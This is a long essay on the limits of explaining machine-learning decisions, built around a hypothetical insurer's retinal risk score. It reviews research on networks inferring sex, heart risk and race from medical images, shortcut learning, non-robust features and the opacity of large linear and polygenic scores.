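The "catch" in the title is a dilemma for decisions that do need explaining. An explanation is meant to let people check that a decision rested on acceptable considerations, which they can do only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they know that, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need a machine that finds its own.

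S makes this dilemma harder, because nobody can judge whether it is an acceptable basis for a premium without knowing what it is. It might reflect early heart disease, or it might reflect ancestry or the cheaper cameras at clinics in poor districts. Robbins's argument suggests that the model should not be used for such decisions until someone finds out what S reflects.

The dilemma is probably too strict as a general rule. People sometimes judge a consideration acceptable only after learning about it. Once doctors learned that high blood pressure was dangerous, for example, insurers had a new reason they could give customers. A machine could make the same kind of discovery, but people would have to acquire the concept before they could accept it as a reason, so Robbins's conclusion holds for Ana for now. In his account, the gap limits where the model should be used rather than defeating the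 purpose of explanation.

### The case against a right to explanation

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) accepts that explanations of automated decisions would be valuable because they could help people judge whether a decision was fair, control what happens to them, and notice wider social harms. But Taylor doubts that there is a *right* to them, because a right has to justify the burden it places on others, and the explanations people want may often be impossible to provide.

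Taylor starts from the idea that one can explain an event, at least partly, by identifying a *difference-maker*, something without which the event would not have happened. It also has to be the right kind for the person asking. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long history of loans. Knowing this may be enough for an applicant who wants to do better next time. Someone who wants to know whether the decision was fair also needs to know why loan history counts. A long history might show that a person handles credit responsibly, or it might matter only because richer people tend to have one.

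The first problem is that complex systems may not yield difference-makers reliably. Taylor adds that an explanation that exists in principle doesn't help if no actual person can get at it. In Ana's case, the engineers have a difference-maker, since her score would be 44 with an ordinary amount of S. But Taylor also requires an explanation to be understandable to its audience, and this one isn't. So even when engineers find a difference-maker, the concept gap can leave people without an explanation they can understand.

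A second problem arises when people want to know why a factor counts. Taylor thinks it may make no more sense to ask a machine for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained on you. The company might have its own reasons, but it often keeps them secret. Ana's insurer could tell her that customers with high scores have made more claims. She would then know why the insurer uses the score, but not why her own score is high or whether S is closer to heart disease or to poverty.

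Finally, Taylor argues that a right to explanation would subject companies to far more scrutiny than bank managers and actuaries ever faced. This objection looks weaker than the others. European companies now have the duty that the Court of Justice described, and American lenders have long had to tell refused borrowers the main reasons for the refusal. Legislators and judges evidently think some of this burden is worth bearing, although a law that requires explanations can't guarantee that good ones exist.

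Taylor proposes instead to judge automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or supports racist policies, that is reason enough to act, even if nobody can find the cause inside the system. This approach works well for unnamed features. A regulator could check whether high scorers claim more often, and whether the model overcharges one ethnic group, without knowing what S is.

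Evidence about outcomes is much less help with personal control, and Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well outcomes can serve each purpose of explanation. Good overall results also leave room for individual mistakes. A model could set fair premiums for nearly all its customers and still be wrong about Ana, and she could not find that out from the regulator's figures.

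## Sex and heart risk read from photographs of the retina

Ana's retinal factor S is imaginary, but real networks have found unexpected things in retinal photographs. The best-known come from Google, where Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients for *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017). A journal published the study in 2018, and most later work on the subject builds on it.

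### What Google's networks could read

About 48,000 of the patients were volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study of people aged 40 to 69. The other 236,000 had attended clinics that use EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. The researchers tested the networks on another 12,026 people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS.

The networks did best on sex, with an AUROC of 0.97 in both groups. Their age estimates for the British volunteers were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 years if they had guessed the group's average age for everyone. They were less accurate on smoking, with an AUROC of 0.71. Their estimates of systolic blood pressure (the upper reading) were off by 11.4 mmHg, compared with 14.6 for guessing the average, and levelled off once the true pressure passed about 150. For body mass index, the networks were only slightly more accurate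 than guessing the average.

High blood pressure can visibly damage the retina, so it makes sense that a network could estimate blood pressure from a photograph. It was more surprising that a network could predict sex, because eye doctors knew of no sign of it in the retina.

Poplin and colleagues produced attention maps, which highlight the regions of a photograph that most influenced the network's output. Three ophthalmologists recorded what 100 maps for each prediction highlighted, without knowing what the network was predicting. For age, smoking and systolic blood pressure, more than 90 percent of the maps highlighted blood vessels. For sex, 78 percent highlighted the optic disc, the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and 71 percent highlighted vessels. For body mass index, nearly all the maps highlighted no specific feature.

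The maps are weak explanations. They came from smaller, less powerful networks than those that produced the headline results, so they may not reflect how the better networks work. They also show only which part of the image mattered. Ophthalmologists examine the optic disc every day, and being told to look there would not help them tell a man's from a woman's.

### Whether heart risk needs a new concept

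Poplin and colleagues also trained a network to predict who would have a major cardiac event, such as a heart attack, within five years, and it reached an AUROC of 0.70. The same photographs reveal age, sex, smoking and blood pressure, which are standard inputs to heart risk calculators. A network that only estimated those four and combined them would also predict heart attacks, so the result doesn't show that the network found a sign of heart disease unknown to cardiologists.

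The study compared several ways of making the prediction. SCORE is a European risk calculator.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Photograph alone | 0.70 |
| Age, blood pressure, body mass index, sex and smoking | 0.72 |
| Those five and the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |

Predictions from the photograph were slightly less accurate than predictions from five facts that a nurse could collect in a few minutes, and adding the photograph to those facts barely improved the result. Only 105 people in the test had an event, so all these figures are uncertain. The photograph's score of 0.70 has a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.74, which includes the score for age alone. The network may have found something new about the heart, but it could have reached 0.70 without doing so.

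This matters for Ana because her insurer already knows her age and whether she smokes. If her retinal score mostly re-estimates those facts, she may be paying for them twice. The insurer could at least tell her something intelligible, such as "your retina looks like that of a 60-year-old", though nobody could yet explain how the network estimates that age from the photograph.

Later research gives more reason to suspect that these predictions rely heavily on familiar risk factors. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, a study of Qatari citizens, found that age and sex appeared to strongly mediate networks' predictions of certain other traits. For example, a network trained to estimate testosterone could do fairly well just by telling men from women.

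In *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images* (2025), researchers trained a network on people with type 2 diabetes. Its risk estimates had a correlation of 0.66 with a standard clinical risk score, but only 0.05 with a genetic score for heart disease. The retinal and clinical estimates therefore share a little under half of their variation. The rest could be new information about the heart or error.

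*Cross-Modal Iteration Distillation for Robust IHD Screening* (2026) describes a network that uses photographs of the retina and four clinical facts to screen for ischaemic heart disease, in which the heart gets too little blood. The researchers used SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs, and the photographs got more credit than the clinical facts. This seems to suggest that the network uses more than familiar risk factors. But some of the photographs' credit may belong to those factors, because the paper suggests that the photographs implicitly contain information about lifestyle, and Google's results show that they contain information about age and sex too.

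A better test compares people with similar risk according to the ordinary risk factors. *Retinal AI risk stratification and cardiovascular event yield across QRISK3 categories* (2026) does this for 49,611 UK Biobank participants. It groups them by QRISK3, a British risk calculator, and compares ten-year event rates between retinal risk groups within each category. But people in one broad category can differ in age by many years, so a network that detected only age could still pick out those more likely to fall ill.

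Newer networks seem to predict better. According to *From retina to heart* (2026), RETFound, a large network pretrained on retinal images, reaches AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.80 for heart attack, stroke and heart failure. These figures aren't directly comparable with Google's 0.70 because the studies cover different people and outcomes. A higher AUROC can also come from estimating a person's age more accurately.

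Some researchers have deliberately used familiar concepts. *Retinal photographs to predict life's essential 8 for cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026) describes a network trained to estimate an existing heart-health score that includes blood pressure, smoking and sleep. An insurer using that network could tell Ana what its output meant, and she could dispute it by having a clinic calculate her actual score.

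*Multi-omic analysis of deep learning-derived phenotypes* (2026) started instead with unnamed features, the latent representations of eye images, and found that they were associated with future heart failure, ischaemic heart disease and dementia. Comparisons with data on anatomy, metabolism and genes suggested that these links reflect diverse biological processes. If S is like these features, it may be a mixture of several things rather than a single undiscovered sign.

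### Sex prediction outside Google

Sex is a clearer example than heart risk of a judgment that relies on concepts humans lack, because the network had no known retinal sign of sex to use. But Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020) that nobody had yet replicated Google's result.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network to predict sex without writing any code. They gave 173,819 retinal photographs from 84,743 UK Biobank participants to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. (The abstract gives 84,743 as the number of photographs, but the paper's table shows that it is the number of patients.) The network reached an AUROC of 0.93 on later UK Biobank photographs and classified 86.5 percent of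 them correctly.

Accuracy fell to 78.6 percent on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, which used a different camera and had many patients with eye disease. Most of the drop came from photographs of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The network was right for 85.4 percent of eyes with a healthy fovea and 69.4 percent of eyes with a diseased one.

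Korot and colleagues took this drop in accuracy as a sign that the network relies on the fovea. That is plausible, but the network had trained mostly on healthy eyes. Disease can make a whole photograph differ from the training photographs, which might lower accuracy whichever part of the eye the network used.

*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study from Singapore, found more evidence that the optic disc carries information about sex. The network had an AUROC of 0.94 when it combined a person's photographs, 0.87 on single photographs, and 0.69 on 649 photographs that did not show the disc. The photographs without the disc also showed a different part of the retina, so the missing disc may not explain the whole drop. An AUROC of 0.69 is still well above chance, so the disc can't hold all the information.

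Korot and colleagues also tested their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it identified the person's sex correctly in 77 percent of them. The researchers suspect it uses variations in brightness too subtle for people to see. If so, people lack the network's concept at least partly because they can't see the differences it depends on.

### Measuring the retina by hand

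Google's result prompted the ophthalmologist Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues to look for sex differences that people could measure. They compared about 40 measurements, including the angles of retinal vessels and the path of the arteries, in 111 photographs of people whose average age was 26. By combining the measurements that differed between men and women, they identified sex with 77.9 percent accuracy.

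Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, object that the group ran all these tests on the same photographs without correcting for the number of comparisons. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, 40 comparisons would produce about two false findings even if men's and women's eyes were identical. They also point out that the measurements came from clinical knowledge, so nobody knows whether a network uses them.

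Later work with hand measurements did slightly better. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) cites 80.4 percent accuracy, compared with 97 percent for AI, and acknowledges that the known measurements are insufficient. However, Google's 0.97 is an AUROC, not the share of photographs the network classified correctly. The paper also found that both men and women with more "masculine" retinas tended to have longer eyes, so part of the unexplained difference may be related to eye size.

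The measurements are combined into a "fundus sex index" from 0 to 1. The group has used it to study new questions, as in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026), which applied it to 1,653 healthy eyes. The index captures only part of the difference between the sexes, but people can calculate it for a new eye and reason with it, which they cannot do with the features inside Google's network.

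### From fourteen guesses to five differences

Delavari and colleagues started with a network instead of a list of clinical measurements. They trained it to predict a person's sex from photographs of healthy eyes, using 3,306 photographs. On test photographs from two sources, its AUROC was 0.66 and 0.73, far below Google's 0.97. A second network, trained on randomly shuffled labels, did no better than chance, as expected.

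Next, the researchers looked for hints about what the network was using. One method produced maps like Google's, which mostly highlighted the optic disc and the vessels. The other altered photographs to push the network's output towards "male" or "female". In the more "male" versions, thick tubes that resembled vessels appeared, and the optic discs became sharper and more prominent. From these pictures, they wrote down 14 specific guesses, such as that men's retinas have more vessel branches or that their optic discs are larger.

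They used the pictures only as inspiration for the guesses, which they tested on photographs the network had never processed. Software traced the vessels, and the researchers outlined the optic discs under an ophthalmologist's supervision. In 100 photographs, they counted nine of the 14 guesses as confirmed. Their table shows ten below the 5 percent threshold, but they left the tenth, vessel coverage around the fovea, out of the next test. They then tested the nine on 400 new photographs, this time correcting for the number of comparisons, and confirmed five.

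The table gives each difference as a multiple of the typical spread among people. The last row shows a guess that failed the second test.

| Difference in men's eyes | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| More points where vessels branch or end | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 |
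| More vessel coverage in the upper quarter nearest the temple | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 |

All the differences shrank in the second test, most by more than half. This often happens when researchers select the strongest results from a small sample, because some of those results are strong partly by chance. Without the second test, the researchers might have taught doctors that men have larger optic discs.

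Even the largest verified difference is small. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's eye has more branching points than a randomly chosen woman's only about 58 percent of the time.

### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn to see the differences, using 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each participant saw 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one man's eye and one woman's, and had to choose the man's. Both groups chose correctly close to 50 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

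The training took about 15 minutes. Participants saw an illustrated presentation on the differences and practised on 50 pairs, with feedback after each choice. Afterwards they did another 100 pairs without feedback.

| Share of pairs correct | Before training | During practice | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Novices | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this result to a study of people who determine the sex of day-old chicks, a job that supposedly takes long experience. When researchers told novices what to look for, the novices quickly did as well as the professionals. In both cases, finding the right feature may have been harder than learning to use it.

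These scores are comparable to an AUROC, because choosing the man's eye from a pair is the same task as ranking a random man's photograph above a random woman's. The participants therefore roughly matched the weaker of the network's two results. Delavari and colleagues say this fits with participants having learned everything the researchers had extracted from the network.

Equal scores are weak evidence for that, because two judges can each get 66 percent of pairs right without getting the same pairs right. Checking whether people and the network made the same mistakes would be more informative.

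It is also unclear which part of the training helped. If the five verified differences were independent, a perfect observer using all of them would be right in about 65 percent of pairs. But the differences clearly overlap, since an eye with more vessel branches will usually have more branching points too. So people did at least as well as the five differences alone would predict, and they may have learned something else during practice. The estimates are too rough to be sure, and the study had no group that practised without hearing about the differences.

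Still, people learned in a quarter of an hour to do something that no ophthalmologist in the study could do before. At least some of the differences between men's and women's retinas are therefore visible, and people had not noticed them. These differences can also be described in ordinary words, such as "a darker ring around the optic disc". Ana's insurer could try the same procedure with S, and if it worked, she might learn to see roughly what raised her premium.

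But she might learn only a small part of it. The participants got about a third of the way from guessing to the 0.97 that Google's network scored. A completeness score would make this comparison more precise. Google trained its network on about 540 times as many photographs as Delavari and colleagues used, and that network may rely on features that their small one never learned. Those features might be visible but not yet described, or too faint or too numerous for a person to use.

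Anatomical differences between the sexes may partly explain how Google's network infers sex from a retinal photograph. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* (2026) found that women's retinas are thinner than men's around the fovea, even after allowing for the length of the eye. But no one has shown that the network detects this difference from a colour photograph.

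A follow-up study shows that the method doesn't always identify a feature people can name. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify the sex of patients with retinas damaged by diabetes, reaching AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The maps highlighted the area around the fovea in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that the disease may develop differently in the two sexes, but say the specific features behind the maps remain unclear.

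### Measured vessels and deep networks

If measurements that people can name predicted as well as a deep network, there would be less need to work out what the network was doing. The University of Lausanne's *Combining AI and traditional eye image features improves disease and gene detection* compares 17 measured traits of retinal vessels, including their width, density and twistiness, with the features that the deep network RETFound extracts.

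The resulting paper, *Comparing tangible retinal image characteristics with deep learning features reveals their complementarity*, reports that single numbers in RETFound's latent representation matched the more complex traits poorly. Weighted sums of many of these numbers matched them better. Training RETFound further to estimate the traits improved the results again, but the estimates were still far from perfect.

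So a trait with a familiar name can be spread across many of a network's numbers, and engineers who examine them one at a time could miss it. Some of Ana's S might be vessel twistiness spread out in this way. But the Lausanne researchers also found that the measured traits and the network's features together predicted disease better than either did alone. Each contained useful information the other lacked, so the traits couldn't replace the network.

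In some tasks, measured traits may be enough. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divided each retina into rings around the optic disc and measured the shape and colour of the vessels in each ring. On one small public collection of photographs, a classifier using these measurements was correct for 91.1 percent of eyes, the same as RETFound. But the task was to recognise eye diseases that ophthalmologists already diagnose from such photographs, so it is less surprising that traits people can name were enough.

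## Telling a real pattern from an artefact of the data

An *artefact* is a regularity that comes from how people gathered or processed the data, not from the thing the model should be judging. If a network predicts well from a feature of eye images that nobody can name, that feature may be a real property of the eye or an artefact of the camera. The network's AUROC can be equally high in both cases.

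*Shortcut learning* is a related problem, in which a model relies on a correlation in its training data that is the wrong basis for its task. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) treats it as one possible cause of unfairness in medical AI. Many shortcuts exploit artefacts, but others rely on real facts. For example, a network that diagnoses heart disease by estimating the patient's age will miss the disease in young people.

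### Models that recognised the hospital

According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, John Zech and colleagues found that models predicted pneumonia by learning where chest X-rays had come from. Models for COVID-19 have done the same.

Some invented numbers show why this works. Two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays. At the first, 300 of the patients have pneumonia, and at the second only 10 do. A network that can only tell the hospitals apart gives every image from the first hospital the same high score and every image from the second the same low one. If ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.78 across both hospitals, but within either one it would do no better than guessing.

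Researchers could catch this shortcut because "hospital" is a familiar concept and someone thought to check for it. An artefact that people have no name for is much harder to look for.

### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists know of no sign of race in X-rays and generally believe that people cannot recognise it there. The networks achieved AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from hospitals not used in training. They achieved 0.87 and 0.90 on chest CT scans from other hospitals, and 0.81 on mammograms.

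The researchers then tested whether something familiar could explain these results, by predicting race from the suspected cause without the image.

| Information used instead of the image | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 at most |

The researchers also tested whether the networks were relying on bone density, which differs on average between Black and White Americans. When they clipped the brightest parts of the X-rays, where bone shows up, the networks still scored 0.94 to 0.96. Networks also did well on images from a single hospital or a single type of machine.

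However, a network trained on data in which disease was equally common across racial groups had an AUROC of only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the table suggests, although the balanced data may also have given the network fewer images to learn from.

Damaging the images reduced the networks' performance surprisingly little. The networks still performed well after a filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray. They scored 0.74 to 0.80 on images with added noise and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred images. On images of 4 by 4 pixels, they did slightly better than chance. In most cases, they performed almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it.

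The information about race seems to be spread across the entire image, at every level of detail. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any feature that carried it. They concluded that the networks don't rely on local differences in how hospitals take X-rays, because the predictions stayed accurate at other hospitals. But hospitals in one country may share habits that affect patients of different races differently, which weakens that inference.

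### The search for a cause

In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) counted how many pixels in each X-ray had each shade of grey and ignored where those pixels were. From the counts alone, their best model distinguished Black patients from all others with an AUROC of 0.77. But that figure comes from images pooled across several hospitals, and models mostly did worse on images from one hospital at a time. Most of the pooled images came from a Boston hospital with a smaller share of Black patients than the others, so recognising that hospital may have helped the model predict race.

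Burns and colleagues also tried full images from one model of X-ray machine, with a fixed voltage and a narrow range of exposures, and the AUROC was still 0.99. This rules out differences between machines as the main cause, but staff can use the same machine in different ways. Stanford's *Hidden Racial Variables* gives the example of two imaging rooms in one hospital whose staff have learned to take pictures from different angles.

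Some evidence supports causes of this sort. Lotter (2024), in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, found that the way staff take X-rays affects AI predictions of race, and that correcting for this makes disease models less likely to miss illness in underserved groups. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, built a system that compares two sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. It attributed race prediction to how the images were taken rather than to anatomy. I give this result limited weight because the system's top answer was right in only 47 percent of test cases where experts knew the difference, and it can only find differences that can be put into words.

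Race prediction also seems to work poorly on X-rays from other countries. In *Lost in Translation*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2026) trained networks on American chest X-rays and tested them on images from Brazil, Spain, India, Japan, China and Vietnam. Predictions of sex and age mostly remained accurate, but predictions of race were far from what national censuses would suggest. A census is only a rough guide to the patients of one hospital, especially in Brazil, where racial categories differ from American ones. It is a better guide in the Asian countries, where over 99 percent of people would count as "Asian" on an American form.

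Results for heart ultrasound are similar. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.85, but race with only 0.63 to 0.71. When the researchers varied how strongly race correlated with age or sex in the training data, the AUROC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. Sex prediction barely changed when they varied the racial mix.

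The most likely explanation is that X-ray networks combine many faint cues, some of which come from how American hospitals image different patients. Nobody has yet found a set of cues that accounts for an AUROC of 0.97.

Researchers got further in explaining how networks predicted sex from close-up photographs of skin lesions, with an AUROC of 0.78. In 2024, a team sorted these photographs into visually similar groups, compared the mostly "male" groups with the mostly "female" ones, and generated pairs of artificial images that the network classified as opposite sexes. They noticed differences in hair, redness and the presence of rulers, among other features. They then reweighted the test photographs so that these features were no longer correlated with sex. The network lost about 44 percent of its performance above chance, and hair alone accounted for about 37 percent. Hair is a real difference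 between men and women, while a ruler next to a lesion is an artefact. One network can use both, so the question of whether its judgment is "real" may have no single answer.

A network that can learn race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and then trained a probe to predict race from their latent representations. The probe reached an AUROC of only 0.64. Still, MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. Although this is only a correlation across models, it is a reason to check whether a diagnostic model relies on demographics.

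### Features that predict well and break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that a feature people can't see can still be a real pattern in the data. When tiny alterations to an image make a classifier fail, they attribute the failure to what they call *non-robust features*, which are highly predictive but brittle.

In their framework, a feature is a function f that turns an image x into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is *robustly* useful if that average stays above zero even after the worst possible small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

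Their best-known experiment began with ordinary photographs, such as one of a dog. The researchers altered the pixels very slightly until a trained network classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They did this to a whole training set, choosing a wrong category at random for each picture, and trained a new network only on the altered pictures. To a person, nearly all the labels would have looked wrong.

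The new network then classified normal photographs from a collection with ten categories. It got about 63 percent right, where guessing would get 10 percent. In a harder version, the wrong labels used in training followed a fixed rule, so every dog was labelled "frog". A network that had learned from visible shapes would have called normal dogs frogs and scored close to zero, but this one got about 44 percent right. The invisible alterations must have contained something that also helps to identify real dogs and cats.

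The experiment shows that a feature people can't perceive can still predict well on new images. The feature may not be a property of cats, though, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs. A quirk in how people gathered or compressed the pictures could have made the feature predictive in both sets.

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that these features are more than accidents of one training set. People may miss them because human eyes are too weak, or because human minds can't grasp patterns spread so thinly across an image. The features may not be entirely alien, though. Buckner cites experiments in which people guessed, better than chance, how a computer would label most of the altered images. Buckner still thinks researchers need a theory of artefacts for deep learning, to separate real properties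 of the world from by-products of the method and to explain which by-products people can safely use.

An artefact can serve as evidence if we know what produced it. Lens flare, for example, can put a bright disc in a photograph where the scene contained no such object. A viewer unfamiliar with the effect might report a strange object in the sky, but one who knows how lenses work can use the disc to infer where the sun was.

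The "riddle" in Buckner's title comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A stone is "grue" if it is green and first examined before 2030, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first examined in 2031 will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. The evidence fits both equally well, but only "green" seems *projectible*, meaning that past cases support predictions about new ones.

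Goodman answered that people trust "green" because they have a long record of using it in successful predictions. A feature that a network has just learned has no such record. "Looks like an X-ray from the first hospital" fitted the pneumonia data well but would fail at a third hospital. People can place some trust in a new word if it is related to older words they already trust, as they might with a new measure of blood pressure. Nobody knows which older words Ana's retinal factor S is related to, so the insurer would have to build a record for it from scratch.

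### Testing retinal factor S

The insurer can do much of this without understanding S. It could start with photographs from clinics that supplied none of its training data, preferably in another country, and check whether people with a lot of S still make more claims. Race prediction from X-rays did well at other American hospitals but badly abroad, so success at a few nearby clinics would prove little. If the pattern didn't hold, S might be an artefact, or it might be a real sign of disease that matters less in a population with different illnesses.

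For a cleaner test, the insurer could photograph the same volunteers on the same day with several makes of camera. Their eyes would not have changed, so a difference in S between cameras would show that the camera affects it. If S stayed the same, it would probably reflect something about the person, but that could still be ancestry rather than health.

Engineers can also alter the images, for example by cropping them, blurring them or evening out the brightness. Sutariya and Petersen found that cropping X-rays to the lungs barely affected a disease network's diagnoses and, on another hospital's images, reduced the racial information in the network from an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.59. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, altered X-rays and brain scans to disguise demographic information and improve the detection of disease. If S vanished when the engineers evened out the brightness,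 they would have a clue that it depended on brightness. However, an altered photograph may differ from anything in the training data, and the score could change for that reason alone.

Brown and colleagues instead intervene on the model, making it encode an attribute such as age more or less strongly and checking whether its errors across groups change as a result. The insurer could use this method to test whether the model uses age as a shortcut, but it would first have to identify age as a possible shortcut.

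In the most demanding test, the insurer would freeze the model, score new customers without letting the scores affect their premiums, and compare the scores with claims several years later. This would expose a pattern that existed only in old records, but a feature that doesn't measure health could still pass. If clinics in poor districts use cheaper cameras, and poorer people fall ill more often, a feature that only detects the camera will predict claims for as long as those clinics keep it. This is a realistic worry because researchers have already trained networks to predict a patient's type of health insurance from chest X-rays that show no disease.

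A good prospective result might be enough for the clinic that uses S to choose whom to invite for a heart scan. The clinic could also run a randomised trial to see whether inviting people by their score saves lives. Ana's insurer needs more evidence, because a model can predict claims well on average and still treat one group badly. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, the rate at which a network missed disease in retinal photographs differed by 43 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80. The insurer should report its model's errors separately by age, sex, ethnicity and district, along with the results of the camera test.

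If S passed every test, the insurer could truthfully tell Ana that her photograph contains something that goes along with higher claims across several countries and cameras, but it could not tell her what that something is. When she asked for a new photograph, she could also ask for a different make of camera. If her score then fell below the cutoff, she would have grounds to dispute the premium, even without knowing what S was.

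## Transparent models with thousands of weak features

Retinal factor S is hard to explain because nobody has a word for it. People can also fail to explain a judgment to which thousands of features each contribute a little, even when every feature has a name and the formula is public.

### A formula anyone can check

A linear score multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

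score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a bank's score is a weighted sum of 2,000 features, all ordinary facts such as how many credit cards someone holds, and the bank publishes every weight. Anyone can see what a single feature does. If the weight on credit cards is −3, one more card lowers the score by 3 points, whatever the values of the other features. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) lists this property, *decomposability*, as one kind of transparency.

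Selbst and Barocas take their stricter test, whether people can simulate the model, from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who calls it *simulatability* in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton asks whether a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He accepts that "reasonable" is subjective, but at ten seconds a term, the bank's formula would take about five and a half hours, which few customers would consider reasonable.

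A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, can have thousands of branches and still be quick to apply, because each person follows only one path through it. A linear score with thousands of features takes longer, because every term can count for every person. Lipton points out that a model with enough features can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The toy network that ranked patients by the brightness of two patches, for example, takes only a few seconds to work through.

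A customer who spent five and a half hours working through the bank's formula would reproduce the score but still have no short explanation of why it was low.

### Polygenic scores

Geneticists use linear scores with even more terms. A *polygenic score* estimates a person's genetic predisposition to a trait such as height or heart disease. To build one, researchers compare many people's DNA at variants, which are places where it commonly differs by a single letter. For each variant, they estimate how much the trait changes, on average, with each copy of one of the letters. A person has zero, one or two copies. *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* describes the most basic form of the score as a linear combination. Researchers multiply the person's number of copies at each variant by the estimated effect, then add up the results.

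None of this is secret. Each variant has a catalogue number, and a laboratory can check which letters a person has.

Early studies of height pointed to six to twelve genes, according to *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine*. A later analysis of over 700,000 people found more than 3,290 variants, which explained about 24 percent of the variation in height. In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues studied 5.4 million people and raised the count to 12,111 variants. These explained about 40 percent of the variation among people of European ancestry, and much less among other groups.

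If 3,290 variants together explain 24 percent of the variation in height, each explains about 0.007 percent on average. Men's heights have a standard deviation of roughly 7 centimetres, so an average variant alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 millimetres.

These counts include only variants strong enough to detect one at a time. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* reports that for a typical trait, the leading variants contribute only a small part of the heritability (the share of variation that comes from genetic differences), and most of the heritability comes from tens of thousands of variants. Even the blood urate level, which looks like a simple trait, can depend on a huge number of variants.

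### The omnigenic hypothesis

*Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* traces the idea that many genes add up to one trait back to R. A. Fisher, who showed in 1918 that many separate genes can together produce smooth variation. For most of the twentieth century, nobody knew how many genes were involved. Even if there were thousands, they might have fallen into a few recognisable groups, such as genes that affect insulin in the case of diabetes.

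*Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* recounts that in 2017 the geneticists Boyle, Li and Pritchard found variants associated with height, schizophrenia, rheumatoid arthritis and Crohn's disease spread across the genome. They proposed the *omnigenic* hypothesis, which holds that a small number of "core" genes act directly on a trait, while most other genes active in the relevant tissue affect it indirectly, because genes regulate one another in dense networks. Active genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so these "peripheral" genes can contribute far more in total even though each one's effect is tiny.

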